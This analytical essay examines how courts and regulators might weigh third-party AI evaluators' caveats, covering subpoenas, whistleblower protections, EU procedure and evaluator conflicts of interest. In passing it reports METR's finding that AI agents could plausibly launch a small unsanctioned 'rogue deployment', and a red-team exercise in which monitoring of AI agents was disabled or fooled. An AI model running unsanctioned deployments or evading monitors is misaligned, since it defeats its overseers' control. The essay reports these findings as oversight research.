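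NDAs commonly allow an evaluator to disclose what the law requires, such as in response to a subpoena, if it first warns the developer. The developer can then ask the court to narrow the subpoena. Section 1060 of California's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret resist disclosure, unless keeping the secret would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Judges often compromise by ordering disclosure but restricting who may see the material. An NDA is therefore more likely to delay and limit disclosure than to prevent it. A lawyer could use a subpoena to seek the evidence about Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR relied on but could not publish.

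A review right, which lets the developer edit or block the evaluator's text, can be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. If the developer has removed a caveat from the final report, nobody outside will know to ask for it. A subpoena should therefore cover drafts and comments as well as the published version.

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states on June 12. It demands records on advertising, user engagement, data, and the treatment of minors and older people. An investigator interested in evaluators would also have to request access agreements and messages about deadlines. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition led by the Iowa Attorney General asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents.

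Government evaluators are harder to call as witnesses. Federal employees generally need their agency's permission to testify in cases to which the United States is not a party, and a state court normally can't force the agency to give it. A California lawyer who wanted a witness from CAISI would have to apply to the Commerce Department. To get one from UK AISI, the lawyer would need British cooperation, because British law on collecting evidence for foreign courts does not allow orders against the Crown or its staff acting officially. In both cases the published report may be all the court gets, so it matters a great deal whether the report qualifies as an official record.

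### What protects an evaluator's staff

An evaluator's employee may want to report a problem without waiting for a subpoena. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so it does not cover employees of METR or Apollo Research. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects an evaluator's employee from retaliation by the evaluator for reporting a suspected violation of law to the government. That protection is of little use if the developer responds by ending the evaluator's access.

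Two federal rules are broader. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects any individual from liability under trade secret law for confidentially revealing a trade secret to an American official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but it does not expressly bar a claim for breach of contract. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to enforce an NDA to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the Commission. That rule could matter if a developer told investors that its models had passed thorough outside testing.

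EU law protects more of the people in a developer's supply chain. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The Directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it prevents an NDA from overriding their rights. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a developer might dispute that METR is a contractor or supplier.

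All these laws protect reports of suspected violations. A short testing window may not be a violation, so an employee who reports only that the work felt rushed may have no protection. The employee is more likely to be protected if the report connects the short window to something the law forbids, such as a false public statement about the test.

### Proof in an EU case

European Commission staff can read an evaluator's caveat online, without any formal procedure. The EU AI Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel could cite the caveat among its reasons.

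The EU's courts have not yet reviewed a fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the closest guide is competition law, where the Commission also investigates and fines companies. In those cases the courts assess evidence freely, mainly by its reliability. They consider who wrote a document, for whom and in what circumstances, and whether its content seems sound. The Commission must still prove the violation, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt.

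Under that approach, the Commission's file could include the invented caveat about six working days from any of the three documents. The website version would carry some weight because its writers had first-hand knowledge and published it before any dispute. The developer's own card would be stronger proof of the six days, since a company has little reason to make an outside test of its model sound shorter than it was. A newspaper's paraphrase would add almost no evidence.

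Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents from the provider, but it does not mention evaluators. The Commission would therefore ask the provider for its agreement and correspondence with METR, while METR could decide whether to help. The provider can't refuse by saying that its contract with METR is confidential, but the Commission must protect any trade secrets it receives. If the Commission doubts the provider's answers, it can appoint experts to test the model. By using a larger token budget or a better scaffold, they could prove or disprove METR's opinion about the scores.

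The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. The developer could submit its own test logs or a statement from another evaluator that had more time. The duty to hear the developer also limits how far the Commission can protect an evaluator that wants to help in secret. In competition cases, if the Commission used a document against a company without disclosing it, the courts disregard the document and uphold the decision only if the remaining evidence supports it. If an evaluator insists on complete secrecy, the Commission may therefore be able to use its information to guide the investigation but not as evidence.

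The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court within two months, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Article 101 allows the EU's courts to cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They tend to defer somewhat to the Commission on complex technical questions, but in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice required judges to check that the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and that it can support the conclusion. A decision that quoted METR's warning about o3 but left out METR's view of the risk would be open to challenge because its evidence was incomplete.

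People harmed by a model can also sue in the courts of EU countries, where national rules of evidence apply. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, will help them with products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. A published caveat could help make the case plausible, and the court could then order the developer to produce the test records.

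## Weighing the evaluator's ties to the developer

When a regulator relies on an evaluator's caveat, either side can question the evaluator's motives. The developer may argue that the evaluator exaggerated the limits of its test to win better access next time. The regulator may argue that an evaluator dependent on the developer's goodwill probably understated those limits. To judge these arguments, a court needs to know what the developer could remove from the text, who paid for the work and what the evaluator stood to lose.

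The evaluator's motives matter little for facts that a court can check. If API logs show that it had six working days, its friendships at the company don't affect that fact. Its motives matter more for its opinions, such as its belief that more time would have raised the scores, and for anything it left out.

### What the developer could remove

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidential information but would not vet METR's conclusions about safety. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat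 the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". OpenAI also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max seven months earlier.

METR's statement is good evidence that the published text reflects METR's real view of GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't evidence of how OpenAI would have handled an alarming report, because METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. A developer has the most reason to use a right to block conclusions when the findings are bad. An evaluator that knows about the right may also soften its first draft, and comparing that draft with the published version would not reveal this.

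Secrecy can also explain why a report has no caveat about time. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and on what timeline, and they refer to it by a codename. METR did not say how long it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and readers can't tell whether it considered the time adequate or could not discuss it. An investigator would have to ask the people who ran the test, since their colleagues may not have known the dates.

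METR had better terms when it assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

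Because of this right, readers know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion. In October, the French trade journalist Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators it was admitting, but a developer can give up that veto and still keep most of the evidence private.

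Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September that outsiders can hardly tell whether evaluators who publish only a verdict investigated well. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that publishing the evidence and methods makes it much harder for companies to get away with "overly-friendly evaluators". Cotra accepted that confidentiality makes complete openness impossible. Even so, a court should give less weight to an opinion based mainly on redacted evidence than to one whose basis it can examine.

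A developer that can edit an evaluator's report can mislead readers more than one that can only redact it. When the evaluator discloses a redaction, readers know that something is missing. But if the developer changes "will probably score higher" to "might score higher", the sentence still looks like the evaluator's own. This can happen even if the evaluator is unpaid, because a contract can still give the developer control over the text. A lawyer should therefore compare the published caveat with the evaluator's drafts before relying on the difference between "might" and "will probably".

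### A report on four companies at once

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models internally. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company.

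METR told its supporters in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access had allowed it to make this statement "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR thus attributes the absence of caveats to better evidence. That explanation is plausible given what METR received, but it appears in a document that also thanked donors for their support, so a sceptical reader should check it against the report's account of its methods.

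Assessing several companies together lets readers compare them, but it can also hide who dropped out. Suppose five companies join such a project, and each can read a draft and then withdraw without being named. If the company with the worst results leaves, readers will see four fairly reassuring assessments and won't know that a fifth existed. None of the four would be false, but together they would make the industry look safer than it is. The contract should let the evaluator name any company that withdraws. Otherwise, readers can't treat the published companies as a fair sample, and they should give no weight to the lack of complaints about a company the report never mentions.

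Company-wide reports have an important advantage over tests tied to a launch. METR argues that evaluators could repeat them periodically, whereas the current standard is to assess a single model at public release. An evaluator that returns every few months has less reason to cut its elicitation short because of a release date. But it has to keep several companies willing to let it back in.

### Who pays, and what money cannot replace

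METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Its money comes mainly from donors, including foundations, pooled funds and individuals. It also receives money from UK AISI and has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering.

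The tokens are worth a substantial amount of money, but METR could probably pay for those it needs for an ordinary test. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. In the earlier example, one full run of 170 tasks cost about $73,000 at standard prices, so one per cent of the $71 million would pay for almost ten runs. But METR's other research may use far more tokens, and donors may spread their commitments over several years.

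METR can't buy an unreleased checkpoint or a model's raw reasoning, however much money it raises, unless the developer agrees to provide it. Access therefore ties METR to developers more strongly than tokens do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes practice among the leading developers that are its members. It states that developers engage outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This may be a sensible way to plan a test, but it lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them.

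Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish between designing a test and controlling the resources needed to run it. They count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, because the company being tested can't withdraw it, but a provider's credits as only partly so. In the twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes that they studied, evaluators who designed a test without controlling its resources never had more than partial independence. The African projects were very different from METR's work on frontier models, but the reason for the result applies to both. An evaluator that relies on a company's resources may avoid findings that could make it lose future access, even if nobody asks it to.

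Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it does not accept separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not take part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most direct rewards for a favourable result, but a company that dislikes a result can still take its next contract elsewhere.

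Anthropic chose a much larger commercial evaluator in September 2026. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

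Accenture is large enough to lose one client more easily than a small evaluator could, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers. It will recover its investment only if developers keep hiring embedded evaluators, and its main business includes helping companies and governments deploy AI. Publishing a caveat that made customers distrust Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. An investigator should also ask how much of Faculty's income comes from Anthropic, since Faculty's managers may depend on the contract far more than Accenture does.

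SecureBio, a charity, has tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A charity can fund some tests with grants and charge for others, so a lawyer who relies on one of SecureBio's caveats should find out who paid for the test it describes. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, but both depend on developers for early access.

Evaluators can also have ties to the regulator. If the European Commission fined a developer partly because of a caveat by METR, the developer could point out that METR earns money from the Commission's AI Office. The contract provides only a small part of METR's income, so this would be a weak reason to doubt METR's measurements, but METR should still disclose the contract in any report the Commission uses. UK AISI's support for METR should also be disclosed if both criticise the same model, since a court might otherwise assume the two had no connection.

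### Anthropic's criteria and METR's critics

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators of frontier models need independence and expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong. To be independent, they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

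METR comes close to meeting the financial part of the criterion. The operational part is harder to meet, because a team that works inside Anthropic depends on the company for access every day. Taken literally, the criterion would exclude every embedded evaluator, so it makes more sense to ask what would happen if the company ended the relationship. METR would still have its other work and its donors' money, but it would have to abandon its assessment inside Anthropic.

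The most direct attack on METR's independence appeared a month earlier, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR and compared the idea to bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No" and makes four main arguments.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to follow the independence rules for financial auditors.

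Gyges argues that free tokens worth millions of dollars compromise METR's independence even though METR refuses cash. Gyges also describes an indirect link to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main backers have invested in the company. Coefficient once funded the organisation from which METR split off, and more recently funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

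**Size.** METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.

**Power.** A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The argument about power is the strongest, and METR partly supports it by saying that its test of GPT-5.6 Sol was not formal oversight. The argument is a good reason not to treat METR as a regulator. It has less bearing on whether METR's account of a test is accurate, because an organisation can describe a company truthfully without having power over it.

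Similarly, an evaluator's statement that it did not have time to check something is more believable when its team is small. For its autumn assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 138 person-days, a substantial amount of time to study one question but far too little to watch over the whole company.

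Social ties are harder to assess than financial ones because they may affect what evaluators notice, even if the evaluators report everything honestly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) quotes Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff. The two groups often know the same people and hold similar ideas about AI's risks, so they may have the same blind spots, and an evaluator can't write a caveat about a test it never thought of running. The remedy is to ask someone outside this circle to review the list of tests; banning evaluators from owning shares in the developer would not help.

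METR's record is the best evidence about whether its ties to Anthropic have kept it from criticizing the company. In March 2026, it published the results of a three-week exercise inside Anthropic, in which one of its researchers, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the company's systems for monitoring AI agents. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on automated research did not adequately support the report's conclusion. This criticism did not end METR's access, since its staff were working at Anthropic again from August 12. In November, METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's next report.

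This record counts against the claim that METR publishes only what Anthropic likes. But in the November review, METR still agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low. A company can tolerate criticism of its survey questions much more easily than a finding that it should not release a model worth billions of dollars. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat METR after a finding like that.

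METR says it is committed to reducing conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts. This would be a useful check on financial ties, which an accountant can trace, but less useful for friendships and shared beliefs.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Companies have long chosen and paid the people who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists tested what happens when they no longer do. The state requires certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, compares this system with an alternative they tested with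 the regulator.

The experiment covered 473 factories and ran for two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers measured the pollution again at a random selection of factories, soon after the auditor's visit.
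- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The other 240 factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely placed a factory within the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

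The random selection makes this strong evidence that the new system caused the improvement. It doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that changing the source of funding is enough. Auditors paid a fixed fee from a central fund might still have copied old readings to save themselves a visit if nobody had checked.

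AI evaluators have adopted only parts of this system. METR takes no money from developers, but the developer decides whether to let it test a new model. Apollo's rule against pay that depends on the outcome resembles the fixed fee, but the client still chooses Apollo and pays it. Neither arrangement includes routine repeat tests by a second team. These would be easier to organise than in Gujarat, because the second team could use a larger token budget to rerun a random sample of tasks on the public version of a model. It would have to allow for any differences between that version and the checkpoint the first team tested.

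The comparison has limits. The smoke in a chimney has a true level that a second engineer can measure, but the highest score a model can reach depends on the tester's effort. The Gujarat auditors also worked in a market where some were willing to invent readings, and there is no evidence that METR or Apollo has done this. The experiment's main lesson for AI is that a checker's formal independence is weak evidence of accuracy when the company being checked chooses and pays the checker.

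Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. Companies would have to pay into a fund, and a separate administrator would select and pay the evaluator. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose a replacement. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008. Sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies for ratings, and a seller that didn't receive a top rating from one agency could go to another.

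One of their proposals applies directly to caveats. An evaluator should be able to report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and this should count as a valid result. A company would then gain nothing by withholding access, because the evaluator would state publicly that it could not vouch for the model. They would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures, because that pay would reward exaggeration. They belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation and might benefit from such a fund, but the cases they rely on are well documented.

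### Which way the ties push

An evaluator that wants to please the developer has a reason to leave caveats out. Whether the caveats it does publish are especially reliable depends on which ones the pressure removed. The table shows how different pressures would change the conclusion, using the specific caveat from the earlier example of Bayes' rule and the same 20% starting chance that the result was too low. The numbers are again invented.

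| Situation | Caveat appears when the result is too low | Caveat appears when it is about right | Chance the result is too low if there is a caveat | Chance if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Pressure removes half of all caveats | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |
| The evaluator drops mainly its weaker caveats | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| The developer removes mainly the well-founded ones | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
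| The evaluator adds a caveat to half the reports that lacked one | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |

If an evaluator's ties to the developer pressure it into dropping caveats at random, the caveats it still publishes are just as reliable as before. The absence of a caveat becomes somewhat weaker evidence that the test was adequate, because more bad tests are now reported without one. A published caveat becomes more credible if the evaluator drops its doubtful complaints and keeps the ones it can prove. This is plausible when an evaluator censors itself, since it will want good evidence before it risks an important relationship.

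A developer with the power to edit has the opposite incentive. It gains most by removing the warnings that would damage it most, and it can leave harmless ones in place to make the report look candid. In the extreme case in the table, the reader learns nothing from whether the caveat is present or absent. The contract terms therefore affect how much weight a published caveat deserves as evidence, as well as a missing one.

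Developers don't always want to remove a caveat about under-elicitation, because saying that a model might be even more capable can sound like advertising. METR's warning that o3 might score higher with more effort did not contradict anything OpenAI wanted customers to believe. The pressure to remove a caveat is greatest when the model is close to a danger threshold and the developer needs the test to show that it is safe. So a missing caveat is least informative in the cases regulators care about most.

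Other motives encourage an evaluator to add caveats. A published caveat protects the evaluator's reputation if someone later discovers an ability that its test missed. A complaint about access can support a campaign for deeper access, which both METR and Apollo want. Donors who worry about catastrophic risk may prefer an evaluator that sounds concerned. If the evaluator adds caveats for these reasons regardless of how well the test went, each caveat is weaker evidence of under-elicitation, as the last row of the table shows. A lack of caveats is still informative, because an evaluator this cautious omits them only when it is fairly confident.

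An analyst can look for signs of which motive was stronger. Caveats written mainly to protect the evaluator tend to be general, because a list of 12 unrepaired failures, with the date and cause of each, is much harder to invent. An evaluator gains little by admitting its own mistake, such as a scaffold that cut off the instructions. Blaming the developer for giving it too little time excuses the evaluator's work but also risks annoying the company it depends on. The analyst can't tell from the wording which of these mattered more to the evaluator, and so should check the complaint against the access logs.

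The timing of the complaint also helps in judging the evaluator's motives. An evaluator that asked for another week before seeing any scores could not have been making excuses for them. If it first mentioned the short testing period after another team had found a dangerous ability, it may have been protecting its reputation.

Comparing an evaluator's reports can reveal developer pressure that no single report would show. Developers took no part in three of the fifteen model evaluations on METR's list, and one of these, on DeepSeek and Qwen, included a clear warning about limited elicitation. METR therefore writes such caveats even when no developer can edit them and it has no access to lose. If its partnership reports had consistently described similar limits in milder terms, that would suggest developers had influenced the wording. Three reports are too few to prove a pattern, but the method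 would work better for an evaluator with a longer record.

### Questions to ask about an evaluator

An investigator can use the questions below to decide how much weight to give a caveat or its absence. If several answers have the same cause, they should count only once.

| Question | If the evaluator published a caveat | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Could the developer edit or block the text? | If so, rely on the exact wording only after checking the drafts | If so, give the silence little weight |
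| Could the evaluator disclose redactions, and did it report any? | If it reported redactions that affected the caveat, ask for the missing evidence | If it could and reported none, the silence counts for more |
| Did the developer choose and pay the evaluator? | If so, a well-documented caveat counts for somewhat more, provided the developer could not edit it | If so, the silence counts for less |
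| Could the evaluator continue its work without this developer? | If so, it had less reason to soften its wording | If so, the silence counts for more |
| Has it published findings this developer disliked, and did it get access again? | If so, worry less that it held back | If so, the silence counts for more, unless the new findings would have been far more damaging |
| Does it put a similar caveat in every report? | If so, the caveat counts for much less | If so, ask why this report is different |
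| Does the caveat blame the developer or the evaluator's own work? | An admission of its own mistake counts for more; check a complaint about the developer against the logs | Does not apply |
| When did it first raise the problem? | A complaint made before it knew the scores counts for more | If emails contain a complaint that the report left out, the silence counts for nothing |
| Does it gain from alarming results, for instance through donations or a campaign for access? | If so, look for specific facts that others can check | If so, the silence counts for more |
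| Has an unconnected team repeated the test with more effort? | If so, rely mainly on the new result | If so, rely mainly on the new result |
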